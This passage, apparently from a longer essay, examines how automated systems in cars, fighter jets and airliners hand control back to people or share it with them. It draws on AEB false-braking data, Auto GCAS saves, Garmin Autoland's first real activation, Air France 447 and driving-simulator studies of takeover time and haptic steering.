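In May 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation into some Freightliner lorries after 18 complaints that they had braked with nothing in the way. According to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*, some of the lorries stopped completely in their lane. The investigation was still open when the magazine covered it in 2026.

Lorry drivers have told US regulators of similar activations set off by the shadow of an overpass or by guardrails on a bend. Land Line's readers are not a random sample of drivers, because it belongs to an association of independent lorry drivers that has criticised the technology. When NHTSA announced a two-year delay to its braking standard for new cars, it said the technology had not progressed as much as expected.

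Eighteen complaints are weak evidence of how often false braking happens. Many drivers never complain to a regulator, and a driver who does may have missed a real hazard that triggered the braking. Calculating a rate would also require the number of lorries and the distance they covered.

If false braking caused many crashes, cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) would be hit from behind more often than cars without it. MITRE (2025) compared the two groups using records of distance travelled, and found that cars with AEB were hit from behind at a lower rate or about the same rate.

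This also supports the main PARTS result, which uses these crashes as its control. If false braking had increased them by 10%, cars with AEB would seem to have spent more time in traffic than they had, and the true reduction in crashes into the vehicle ahead would be 44%, not 49%.

False braking is unlikely to cancel out the benefit of AEB, because the benefit is so large. Vehicles with AEB in the injury study ran into the vehicle ahead 115,223 times. If AEB cut such crashes by 49.1%, there would have been about 226,000 without it, so it prevented roughly 111,000. False braking would have to cause that many extra crashes among the same vehicles to cancel out the benefit, and MITRE would probably have noticed. But an average can hide a few badly designed models. The PARTS data also leave out heavy lorries, which take longer to stop and whose handling depends on the load, so they can't settle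 the Freightliner question.

### Counting the pilots Auto GCAS saved

The US Air Force has no comparison like this for Auto GCAS and counts saves instead. An earlier AFRL count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014.

A save is a judgement that the pilot would otherwise have hit the ground, and in some cases there is little doubt. *NASA collision avoidance system saves unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Kamlet, 2016) describes the student who passed out in a hard turn that year. His aircraft rolled to about 135 degrees, partly upside down, and dived at full power until it was supersonic. His instructor called "recover" three times and lost sight of him. The system activated at about the third call, and the aircraft levelled out around 3,000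 feet above the ground. The student woke up during the recovery.

Cases in which the pilot was awake are harder to judge, because he might have pulled up half a second later. The system triggers so late that he probably had not noticed the ground, but this does not prove that the aircraft would have crashed. AFRL, which helped develop the system and has an interest in its success, does not explain in either count what makes a save "confirmed".

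AFRL also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying a working aircraft into the ground, which matches the designers' target. Measuring the real figure would require counting both the saves and the ground collisions among aircraft that had the system. Comparing ground collisions per flight hour before and after 2014 would be even more convincing, since no one would have to judge what a pilot would have done.

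The system does not prevent mid-air collisions, which account for about 24% of F-16 losses. According to AFRL, the Air Force had lost an average of one F-16 a year this way, most recently in 2016. AFRL has flight-tested a combined system that avoids both the ground and other aircraft, but the Air Force could not put it into service without a suitable data link between aircraft. The Pentagon estimated that the combined system would save 18 aircraft and eight pilots by 2040 across the F-16 and F-35 fleets.

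### The first real use of Emergency Autoland

Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, designed Emergency Autoland mainly for when the pilot passes out or dies. A passenger can start it by pressing a button. It also starts by itself if the pilot doesn't touch the controls for a certain time or the cabin loses pressure. It then picks an airport, flies there, makes announcements on the radio, lands and shuts down the engines.

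Garmin Emergency Autoland was first used outside tests and demonstrations on 20 December 2025, on a Beechcraft King Air B200 flying from Aspen to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver with only two pilots on board. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that, according to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks and the system engaged automatically. It is designed to descend to 15,000 feet first and to begin the landing sequence only if the pilots don't intervene, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*.

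The pilots didn't intervene. Buffalo River's chief executive, Chris Townsley, said they chose to leave the system on and monitor it, and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. They were in cloud over mountains, with ice forming on the aircraft, and didn't know why the pressure had failed. Townsley also said they couldn't use only part of the system and do the rest themselves.

Meanwhile, an automated voice was telling air traffic control that the pilot was incapacitated and that the aircraft would land in 19 minutes. On the emergency frequency, another pilot heard someone report the loss of pressure, apparently through an oxygen mask. The tower controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a radio, cleared it to land on any runway and held other traffic. It landed safely.

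The event showed that the system could fly a real aircraft to a runway and stop it there, in bad weather and without preparation. It is weaker evidence that the system prevented an accident, because both pilots were conscious and had oxygen, and they might well have landed safely themselves. Autoland also selected the airport where they had already planned to land, so the flight did little to test its ability to choose one. The explanation for the pilots' decision comes from their employer. The Federal Aviation Administration opened an investigation, and the US National Transportation Safety Board began collecting information to decide whether to do the same.

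By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, and it had only one recorded real-world activation (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). Nearly 250 of those aircraft received it after delivery, and it is available on more than 15 models (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*). The regulator first certified Autoland in May 2020.

One success is very weak evidence of reliability, since a system that worked only half the time would have an even chance of succeeding on its first use. Showing with 95% confidence that Autoland works at least nine times in ten would take 29 successes in a row. At one use in more than six years, that will take a very long time even if the fleet grows quickly. Confidence in Autoland therefore has to come almost entirely from tests.

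The single activation is more informative about false alarms. With so many aircraft flying, a system that often took over without reason would probably have landed an aircraft at the wrong airport by now. But pilots can cancel an unwanted activation, and some may have done so without reporting it.

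## What happens when the machine hands an emergency back to a person?

Emergency Autoland takes control when the pilot no longer can, but many automatic systems run the machine in normal conditions and hand it to a person when something happens that they can't handle.

Bainbridge explained in 1983 why handing an emergency back to a person tends to go badly. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest, including abnormal conditions, to the operator. She was writing mainly about process plants, where researchers had found that experienced operators moved a process from one level to another smoothly, with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones made the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has mostly been watching the automation may perform like a beginner. But a takeover usually means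 something is wrong with the plant, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over at once acts on very little information. Monitoring doesn't provide this picture, because even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Keeping a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the correction no longer works.

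Bainbridge based her argument more on general findings about skill and memory than on measurements of takeovers, and de Winter and colleagues later called the experimental evidence for lost skill scarce. But automation can also stop people from acquiring a skill. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned by manual control, and that later generations would not have the same skills. The crash of Air France flight 447 fits this concern better than it fits the loss of skills already learned.

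### Air France 447

Early on 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising over the Atlantic at about 35,000 feet. Eight minutes after the captain left two copilots in the cockpit and went on a rest break, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The times below come from *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, which used data from the flight recorders recovered from the seabed in 2011.

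| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust. One copilot takes the controls |
| 11 s | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 s | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts, and sounds for 54 seconds without a break |
| About 1 min 37 s | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
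| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right in two seconds. The copilot who was flying corrected the roll with large movements of the stick and pulled the nose up. The aircraft lost speed as it climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. The other copilot told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose a little, but the aircraft kept climbing to about 38,000 feet.

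The aircraft then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose, but this pilot kept pulling it up for most of the stall warning. The original fault was brief, and all three speed displays agreed again about a minute after the disconnection, but by then the aircraft was already leaving the range in which it could fly.

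The aircraft's computers had detected that the speed measurements were unreliable, but the crew received no message about this. They received only a quick succession of messages about systems that had stopped working as a result. One message gave a maximum speed but none gave a minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. An altitude alert also sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds.

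The stall warning became misleading because the computers treated the wing-angle measurements as invalid when the measured speed was very low. The warning stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall, then came back when the copilot lowered the nose and the measurements became valid. BEA found that he appears to have responded at least twice by pulling the nose up again, which silenced the warning.

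The aircraft had also become harder to fly. Without reliable airspeed readings, the computers switched to a reduced mode that had no stall protection and changed how the aircraft responded to sideways movements of the stick. BEA thought the copilot may not have fully realised this, and may have believed the aircraft could not stall.

Neither copilot had much chance to learn what to do. They had practised stalls in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at around 10,000 feet and knowing the warning was coming. The margin before a stall is much smaller at cruising height. BEA also found that crews got no practice in flying by hand at high altitude, where the autopilot normally flies.

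BEA compared the flight with earlier cases in which airliners lost their speed readings in cruise. Almost all the crews that heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant, and none carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speed. BEA concluded that other crews could easily have ignored the first warning too. But the earlier aircraft had stayed close to their flight paths, so the gap in training usually did no harm.

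*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a successor to *Ironies* on this point, argues that specialists treat variation in human performance as a liability to be removed by training, procedures, design and automation, although none of these would work without people's ability to adapt. The crews described earlier support this, since they coped without following the procedure. But the same freedom allowed one copilot to pull the nose up, and an argument for adaptability has to take his case into account too.

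### The stages of a takeover

A driver taking over from an automated car goes through much the same steps as a pilot. The driver notices the request, looks at the road, works out the situation, decides what to do, moves hands and feet to the controls, and then steers or brakes until the car is stable. The steps overlap, and some people act before they understand what is happening.

Researchers can time several of these steps, such as when the driver's eyes reach the road or hands reach the wheel. The usual measure is takeover time, from the request to the driver's first real input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) defines that input as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

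This measure leaves out the final step and reflects little of the driver's understanding. The Air France copilot did well on it because he moved the stick within a few seconds, but the crew took about ten seconds to recognise that the speeds were wrong and never identified the stall.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of takeover times. It combines 129 studies with 4,556 participants, which reported 520 average takeover times for different conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it shows how long they chose to take rather than how fast they could take over.

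In a typical experiment, the participant sits in a driving simulator and reads, plays a game or watches a film while the car drives itself. The system then asks the participant to take over, often because a crashed vehicle is blocking the lane. Zhang and colleagues averaged the differences found in studies that had tested two versions of the same situation.

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
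|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device, against not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, against alert with nothing else to do | +1.19 s* |
| Traffic nearby, against none | +0.49 s* |
| Hands-free visual task, against no task | +0.29 s |
| Longer time budget, against a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Second takeover, against the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, against a visual signal only | −1.41 s* |

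\* From only four or five studies.

A handheld device appears to delay a driver's takeover much more than a screen fixed to the dashboard, probably because the driver has to put it down first. Talking on the phone may cause even less delay. Liang and colleagues list an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016) in which young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. With a phone conversation, the times were 2.76 and 3.66 seconds. Heavy traffic added about 0.9 seconds, and the conversation added less than 0.2 seconds.

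Sleepiness is harder to assess, and Zhang and colleagues could not include it in their wider comparison because many studies did not record how drowsy the drivers were. The result for closed eyes comes from a few experiments, and a driver who has actually fallen asleep on a long drive may need much longer to take back control.

Almost all these times come from simulators; only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Volunteers in a simulator usually expect something to happen, and they responded one second faster to their second takeover request. An owner who has not seen a takeover request for months has neither advantage. But volunteers also know they can't be hurt, so some may respond less urgently than they would on a road.

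Responses are faster in records from real automated cars, where Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. But those drivers were probably trained testers who were already watching the road, so the average is a poor guide to how quickly a customer reading e-mail would respond.

### Why the average is misleading

Takeover times are skewed, with most drivers responding fairly quickly and a few taking far longer. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that collisions are outliers in this distribution. An average takeover time of three seconds therefore doesn't show that seven seconds is enough for every driver. The average can also leave out the most dangerous cases, because a driver who never responds has no takeover time.

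Liang and colleagues list an experiment from 2018 in which older drivers were reading when the request came. Their mean takeover time was 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. Suppose that the individual times follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for skewed data. Then

σ² = ln(1 + 1.84² / 4.33²) ≈ 0.166, so σ ≈ 0.41, and

μ = ln(4.33) − σ² / 2 ≈ 1.38,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms of the times. The median driver would take e^μ, or about 4 seconds. But about one driver in 12 would need more than 7 seconds, and one in a hundred would need more than 10.

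Even these figures are optimistic, because the driver must act before the time budget ends. At 120 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² must start braking 2.1 seconds before it would reach a stationary obstacle. A driver with a seven-second budget therefore has only 4.9 seconds to start braking fully, and on the same curve about three in ten would be too late. Some of them could still steer around the obstacle. The real share would probably also be smaller because the experiment was not urgent, and people hurry when they see danger. Still, many drivers can be late even when the mean is well within the budget.

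Zhang and colleagues also found that the mean and standard deviation of takeover time rise together, with a correlation of 0.82. Whatever slows the average driver usually slows the slowest drivers by more. A phone that adds 1.3 seconds to the average could therefore add several seconds for the slowest drivers, who matter most to the designer.

### Why a quick takeover may be a poor one

Drivers respond sooner when they have a shorter time budget, but studies that also looked at what drivers did next suggest that more warning is better. Liang and colleagues report that tight budgets produce fast takeovers with overreactions, such as braking or steering too hard, and that longer budgets produce steadier driving and fewer accidents. Zhang and colleagues measured only takeover time, and judging systems by that measure alone would favor giving drivers less warning.

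In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers travelling at 120 km/h took 2.10 seconds on average to respond when they had a time budget of five seconds, and 2.89 seconds when they had seven. With the longer budget, they responded 0.79 seconds later but had 1.21 seconds more left afterwards. Liang and colleagues call the time left after the response the takeover buffer. A slower response with a larger buffer is probably better than a quick response with a smaller one, because the driver has more time both to look and to correct a mistake.

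Hand movements are an especially poor guide to whether a driver is ready to take over. Liang and colleagues describe studies in which drivers took about the same time to get their hands and feet to the controls whatever the situation, perhaps because the movement is partly a reflex. A driver can therefore have both hands on the wheel without knowing there is a car in the next lane.

### More time, earlier warning and more practice

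The studies that Liang and colleagues compare recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Experiments most often use seven seconds, but Gold and colleagues found that drivers given that long still had a poor grasp of the situation. Wu and colleagues (2024) tested budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds at 60 km/h and recommended 15. The mean takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with the 3-second budget to 3.47 with 11 seconds, then fell to 3.08 with 15 seconds. Drivers evidently didn't need all 15 seconds to begin acting, so the benefit must lie in how they used the remaining time.

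The recommendations differ partly because researchers have different goals. In one study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15, while another recommended 10 seconds to make the takeover efficient as well as safe. If the request comes very early, a driver who sees nothing wrong may treat it as a false alarm and ignore it. The rules for approving Level 3 cars set their own limits on the warning time.

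The main obstacle to giving drivers more time to take over is how far ahead the car can detect a problem. At 120 km/h, a car travels 500 metres in 15 seconds. It can use its map to give several minutes' notice of planned roadworks or the end of a motorway, but not of a load that has just fallen off a lorry or the failure of one of its own sensors. More time is therefore easiest to provide for the least urgent takeovers.

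To make better use of the time, a staged warning first tells the driver to get ready, and only later to take over. The evidence for it is indirect. Zhang and colleagues left out 16 records in which drivers received more than one cue at different moments, because they couldn't tell which cue the drivers had responded to. They found, from only a few studies, that drivers responded about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. An early "get ready" might have the same effect, but it might also be one more alert to ignore. The sounds in the Air France cockpit show how badly several alerts can combine.

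Practice is another remedy. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift or, where that is impractical, practise in a simulator. The second-takeover result suggests that even one rehearsal helps, at least within the same experiment. But nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than set responses. BEA identified a related problem with training, which is that pilots who know which fault is coming don't experience the surprise that disrupts them in flight. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least experience. Airlines can require such training, but car owners usually receive none.

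### Watching the driver

A car could also adjust the time budget to the driver's state. If a camera shows that the driver is holding a phone, the car could request a takeover sooner, and if the driver's eyes have been closed for a while, it might not hand over at all. Robohub's *Split-second decisions* (2017) describes a plan by the European project VI-DAS to calculate how long the driver would need from their gaze, blinking and head position, combined with the traffic outside. Liang and colleagues report that another group has adjusted the budget based on how visually distracted the driver was and how many takeovers they had already done.

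This approach addresses the right problem, because the same seven seconds may be too long for one driver and much too short for another. Liang and colleagues favour it for that reason, but they describe the research as emerging, and nobody has yet tested their hypothesis about how budget, takeover time and performance are related.

A camera measures only where a driver's eyes point. Someone staring at the road may be thinking about something else, like Bainbridge's operators who wrote down numbers without noticing them. Steering wheel sensors have the same weakness because they detect only hands. Monitoring should therefore be better at identifying drivers who are clearly unfit to take over than at confirming that a driver is ready. This is still useful, because clearly unfit drivers probably account for a large share of the slowest takeovers.

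### Handing over gradually

The automation could keep part of the control while the driver settles in, rather than switching off at once. Zhou, Chai and colleagues tested this with 32 drivers in a simulator in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy* (2021). After the takeover request, the car either gave the driver full control or blended the driver's commands equally with the automation's. The car ahead braked as hard as it could, one second after the request in the ordinary version and at the same moment as the request in the urgent version.

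On average, the smallest time to collision during a takeover was longer with shared control in both versions, and 26 of the 32 drivers improved by more than 0.2 seconds in the urgent one. But drivers generally braked later with shared control, possibly because they were leaving some of the work to the automation. In the urgent version, the differences between drivers also grew, and several drivers crashed with shared control. Its benefit is therefore doubtful when the slowest drivers are the concern, because it improved the average but left some people worse off.

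An equal blend also weakens a good driver's response. If the driver commands 8 m/s² of braking and the automation commands none, the car brakes at 4 m/s² and needs twice the distance to stop. To explain the crashes, Zhou and colleagues point to the higher mental workload that some drivers reported, not to this weaker braking.

A more basic problem with the experiment's design is that the "automation" replayed an experienced driver's driving, so it stayed competent after the supposed sensor failure. A real car that hands over because its sensors have failed has little to contribute to blended control. Gradual transfer makes most sense when the automation still works but is approaching a limit it can predict. Transfer through the steering wheel also raises the question of how the driver and the automation sense each other's forces.

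### If nobody responds

These remedies all make it more likely that the driver takes over in time, but none guarantees it. In 2017 Riender Happee, who coordinated a European research project on takeovers, told Robohub that his group was close to concluding that the car must always be ready to resolve the situation by itself. He suggested that if the driver was not in a fit state, the car could stop in the safety lane instead of handing over. Such a stop is a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which the definition of Level 3 does not require.

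The system's designer has to choose when automatic braking starts. Suppose a car travelling at 120 km/h issues a takeover request 233 metres before an obstacle, which is seven seconds away at that speed. If the car keeps its speed and the driver does nothing, it hits the obstacle at 120 km/h. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s² from the moment of the request, it reaches the obstacle after 10 seconds, at 48 km/h. Braking at 2.4 m/s² would stop it just short of the obstacle without any help from the driver.

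Slowing down at once therefore gives the driver more time and makes a failure to respond less harmful. But the car also slows down for every driver who would have taken over smoothly, and cars behind have to react. If requests are frequent, the slowing itself becomes a nuisance activation.

Choosing where to stop is harder. A car needs little more than working brakes and a rough estimate of the lane's path to stop in its own lane, but it then becomes a stationary hazard on a motorway that other drivers and systems have to avoid. A car is much safer once it reaches the hard shoulder, but to get there it has to find a gap, change lanes and check that the shoulder is clear. Those tasks need the sensors and software whose limits may have caused the takeover request. In a tunnel, on a level crossing or in the path of a fire, even a perfect stop could leave the occupants in more danger than driving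 on slowly.

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that a system should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and inexpensive. Where the process can wait for several minutes, a person can work out what is wrong and shut it down. Where it fails within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Some processes, such as flying an aircraft, can't simply be shut down, so something has to stabilise them first.

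For an aircraft, the nearest equivalent to stopping at the roadside is landing, and on the first real use of Emergency Autoland, the landing was 19 minutes away when the system announced it. Until an aircraft lands, its safe state is steady flight, which the A330's reduced control mode came fairly close to providing. According to BEA, this mode held the aircraft practically level without any forward or backward movement of the stick, although the pilot had to correct the roll. But the engines were producing less thrust than level flight required, and in this mode the aircraft could slow down until it stalled without anyone touching the stick.

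An automatic mode that kept the wings level and held a suitable nose angle and thrust would not have needed the speed readings. It would have had to work for only about a minute, until the readings came back.

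## Can a person and a machine steer at the same time?

If the driver and the automation steer together, the driver's hands stay on the wheel, so neither has to hand over control. Engineers must then combine the two steering commands into one, either in software, which averages them, or at the steering wheel, where a motor and the driver push on the same rim.

### Averaging two commands

In cars whose steering wheel has only an electrical link to the road wheels, software can blend the driver's command u_d with the automation's command uₐ, using the formula given earlier. Written with the driver's share of authority, a = 1 − λ, it is

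u = a·u_d + (1 − a)·uₐ.

Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of the road. The driver steers 4 degrees left to go round it and the automation steers 4 degrees right. Counting left as positive, an equal blend gives

u = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−4) = 0,

and the car drives straight into the obstacle, although either command alone would have avoided it.

Changing the weight helps only if it gives one party nearly all the authority. If the car needs at least 3 degrees of steering in either direction to clear the obstacle, it does so only when a is at least 0.875 or at most 0.125, and every weight in between causes a crash. If the person and the machine both steer left, by 4 and 6 degrees, every blend lies between those values and clears the obstacle. Blending is therefore safe when the two agree on direction and differ only on how sharply to turn.

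One remedy is for the automation to steer in the direction the driver has chosen. Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, built automation that planned a new path every 0.3 seconds, starting from the current angle of the steering wheel, so if the driver had begun to turn left, the new path would tend to go left too. But this works only after the driver has moved the wheel, and 0.3 seconds is a long time if the obstacle is one second away. The automation may also follow the driver toward a cyclist.

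### Two forces on one wheel

Haptic shared control, which works through the sense of touch, keeps the steering wheel connected to the road wheels and adds a motor that turns the steering wheel. The motor acts like a spring between the steering wheel's current angle and the automation's target angle. The stiffness is how hard the motor pulls for a given difference between those angles.

*The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, 2020) compared a soft steering motor (about 6 newton-metres per radian) with a stiff one (about 18). If the automation is aiming for 40 degrees and the driver wants to keep the wheel straight, the driver needs about 4 newton-metres of torque against the soft motor and 13 against the stiff one. On a wheel 38 cm across, that takes about as much force as holding up 2 kg and 7 kg, respectively.

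The driver learns the automation's intention from this pull. Its direction shows which way the automation is steering, and its strength shows how far the wheel is from the intended angle. A driver who agrees can relax and let the wheel turn. A driver who disagrees can grip harder and tense both arms, which makes the arms act like a stiffer spring. Leaving out other forces, the wheel settles at the angle

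θ = (k_d·θ_d + kₐ·θₐ) / (k_d + kₐ),

where θ_d and θₐ are the angles at which the driver and the automation are aiming, and k_d and kₐ are their stiffnesses.

This is again a weighted average, with the driver's share a = k_d / (k_d + kₐ). If the driver's arms have a stiffness of 6 (an invented figure), the driver has half the authority against the soft motor and a quarter against the stiff one. Tensing the arms to 18 raises those shares to three-quarters and a half. The driver sets the weight by tensing or relaxing the arms, without a button or software that has to guess.

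If the driver and the automation pull the wheel in opposite directions with equal force, it stays straight, so haptic shared control doesn't remove the conflict at the obstacle. But the driver can feel the conflict and either push harder or give way. With blending, the driver turns the wheel left as usual and only learns from the car's path that something is wrong. Resolving the conflict by feel takes time, though, and a frightened driver may grip hard without having decided anything.

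### One second to steer

The experiment on soft and stiff motors tested 48 drivers aged 20 to 30 in a simulator. They travelled at a constant 60 km/h and could not control their speed. A pedestrian, a deer or another vehicle came in from the right and stopped in their lane 17 metres ahead, about a second away, and the automation steered left around it.

Sixteen drivers had the soft motor and 16 had the stiff one. For the other 16, the software ignored the driver's steering during the manoeuvre, although they could still feel the wheel being pulled. The researchers told everyone that the automation would always help, and it did for eight obstacles. Then it failed once without warning. For half of each group, it did nothing when an obstacle appeared, and for the other half, it steered into oncoming traffic when there was no obstacle. The table shows how many of these events ended in a collision.

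| What the automation did | Soft motor | Stiff motor | Driver's steering ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered correctly | 29 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 0 of 128 |
| Did nothing | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Steered into oncoming traffic | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

When the automation was right, drivers caused most of the problems by resisting it. The automation avoided every obstacle when it steered alone, but drivers with the soft motor hit more than a fifth of them. When the automation steered into traffic, five of the eight drivers with the soft motor saved themselves, compared with one of the eight with the stiff motor. When the automation did nothing, the differences could be due to chance.

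Bhardwaj and colleagues did not measure how much effort drivers used against the faulty automation. Drivers with the stiff motor said they recognised the mistake but found it hard to overpower the motor in time. This is plausible, since the stiff motor pulled three times as hard as the soft one for the same difference in angle. A few of these drivers also swung past the edge of the road while avoiding real obstacles, perhaps because they fought the motor at first and then suddenly gave way when they saw the obstacle.

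The researchers had also expected drivers whose steering was ignored to take longer to resume control afterwards, but there was no significant difference.

The experiment exaggerates the need to steer. On a dry road, a car that braked at 8 m/s² from 17 metres away would reach the obstacle at only about 9 km/h, so automatic braking would nearly have been enough. Steering has a larger advantage at higher speeds. Because drivers were promised that the automation would always help, its failure probably surprised them more than it would surprise a driver who knew its limits.

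### Four seconds to steer

*Who's the Boss?* gave drivers more time. Eleven people drove a simulated military vehicle at 36 km/h, and each obstacle appeared 40 metres ahead, or four seconds away. Each run had ten obstacles. The driver could not see two of them, and the automation failed to detect another two. The drivers had been warned that this would happen, but did not know when.

The researchers tested three arrangements. In the first, the driver and the automation shared control through the wheel throughout. In the second, the automation steered until the driver pressed a button to take over. In the third, the driver steered until the automation predicted a collision and took over with a stiffer motor. The table shows the number of obstacles hit in each arrangement.

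| Who could detect the obstacle | Shared through the wheel | Driver takes over | Automation takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 of 198 | 5 of 198 | 3 of 198 |
| Only the automation | 3 of 66 | 4 of 66 | 19 of 66 |
| Only the driver | 2 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 0 of 66 |

Half of the 38 collisions happened when the automation took over to avoid something the driver couldn't see, and drivers were often unwilling to let go of the wheel. This was the only situation in which the number of collisions differed significantly between the arrangements. Sharing through the wheel had the fewest collisions overall, with 6 out of 330, but 11 drivers are too few to show that it was better than the button, which had 10.

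Working together also introduced some mistakes. Driving alone, the participants avoided all 264 obstacles that they could see, and the automation avoided all 24 that it could detect. Together they hit 9 of the 594 that both could detect.

Haptic shared control did much better here than in the one-second emergency, probably because the drivers had time to feel a disagreement with the automation and resolve it. They also expected the automation to miss one obstacle in five. Bhardwaj and colleagues caution that people may handle a fault very differently when it is rare.

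### How to set the weight

Designers often make the automation stiffer as the risk rises. Marcano, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of critical maneuvers based on shared control*, tested a system that normally limits the motor's torque to a gentle 3 newton-metres. If the system predicts that a motorcycle entering the lane will come within 50 metres, it raises the limit to 12 and steers the car towards the right-hand edge of its lane.

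For overtaking, the same system combines risk with the driver's intention, which it infers from the car's sideways movement. If the driver pulls out while an oncoming vehicle is near, the motor resists with up to 8 newton-metres. If the road is clear, the resistance eases so the driver can overtake. Eight drivers tried both functions in a simulator, and Marcano and colleagues report improved safety and acceptance compared with no support. They also had to add damping to the wheel, because a stiffer controller tends to become unstable.

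Risk can also be a reason to give the automation less control. *Human-Machine Adaptive Shared Control for Safe Automated Driving under Automation Degradation* (Huang, Lv and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for automation that still works but has become less reliable, for example because a steering component is faulty. The system predicts where the automation's commands will take the car in the next half-second. The closer that path comes to the edge of the safe area, the less control the automation keeps and the more the driver has to do.

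The two designs therefore respond to high risk in opposite ways. Each is sensible if the designer is right about who is causing the danger, but a measure of risk alone doesn't show who is. If Marcano's system mistakes a shadow for a motorcycle, it becomes strongest when the driver needs to correct it.

A system could also give drivers more authority when they are alert and less when they are distracted. Huang and colleagues note that it is still difficult to identify a driver's state correctly in complex situations. Grip is easier to measure than attention, but a driver may grip the wheel firmly after seeing the danger or merely from being startled.

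A third method, from Owan, Garbini and Devasia's *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control* (2015), sets the machine's share of control to one minus its probability of failing. Their robot arm had to put a peg into a hole whose position it knew only roughly, while a person watched through a camera and guided the peg. If the error in the surface's expected position has a standard deviation of 10 mm, the machine has 98% of the authority when the peg is 20 mm from that position, 84% at 10 mm, and half at the expected position.

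The person could also feel how confident the machine was, because the forces guiding the person's hand weakened as the machine's share of control fell. Together they could complete the task with more than five times the error in the hole's position that the robot could tolerate alone. Near the hole, the weight sometimes fluctuated rapidly when the two disagreed, so Owan and colleagues smoothed its changes over about a tenth of a second.

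Their extension to several independent kinds of failure appears to contain a mistake. It sets the machine's share of authority to one minus the probability that all the failures happen together, but any one of them could ruin the task. If there are two kinds of failure, each with a 50% chance, the formula gives the machine 75% of the authority, although the chance that neither happens is only 25%.

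Their method also leaves out the person's uncertainty. If the person and the machine estimate the same position with independent errors, the standard statistical rule is to weight each estimate by the inverse of its variance. A person with a typical error of 5 mm would then get 80% of the authority against a machine with a typical error of 10 mm. This rule works well for finding a hole, where the true answer probably lies between the two estimates. It fails for the obstacle in the road, because a path between two safe paths can hit the obstacle.

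### Predicting whether the person will override

Blending also requires the person to keep giving commands, which is tiring over a long task. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) instead describes a method that gives control to the person or the machine, one at a time, and determines when to switch. The machine estimates p, the probability that the person will override it when it has not offered to hand over control.

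Suppose the machine is in control, and let D be the amount by which switching to the person would reduce the future cost, such as tracking errors. Taking over costs the person h, mostly in attention, and arranging a handover costs the machine m. If the person tries to override without an offer, the expected gain is pD − h. If the machine offers control and the person accepts, the gain is D − h − m. An override alone is therefore better than doing nothing when D is greater than h/p, and better than an arranged handover when D is less than m/(1 − p). Both conditions can hold only if

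p > h / (h + m).

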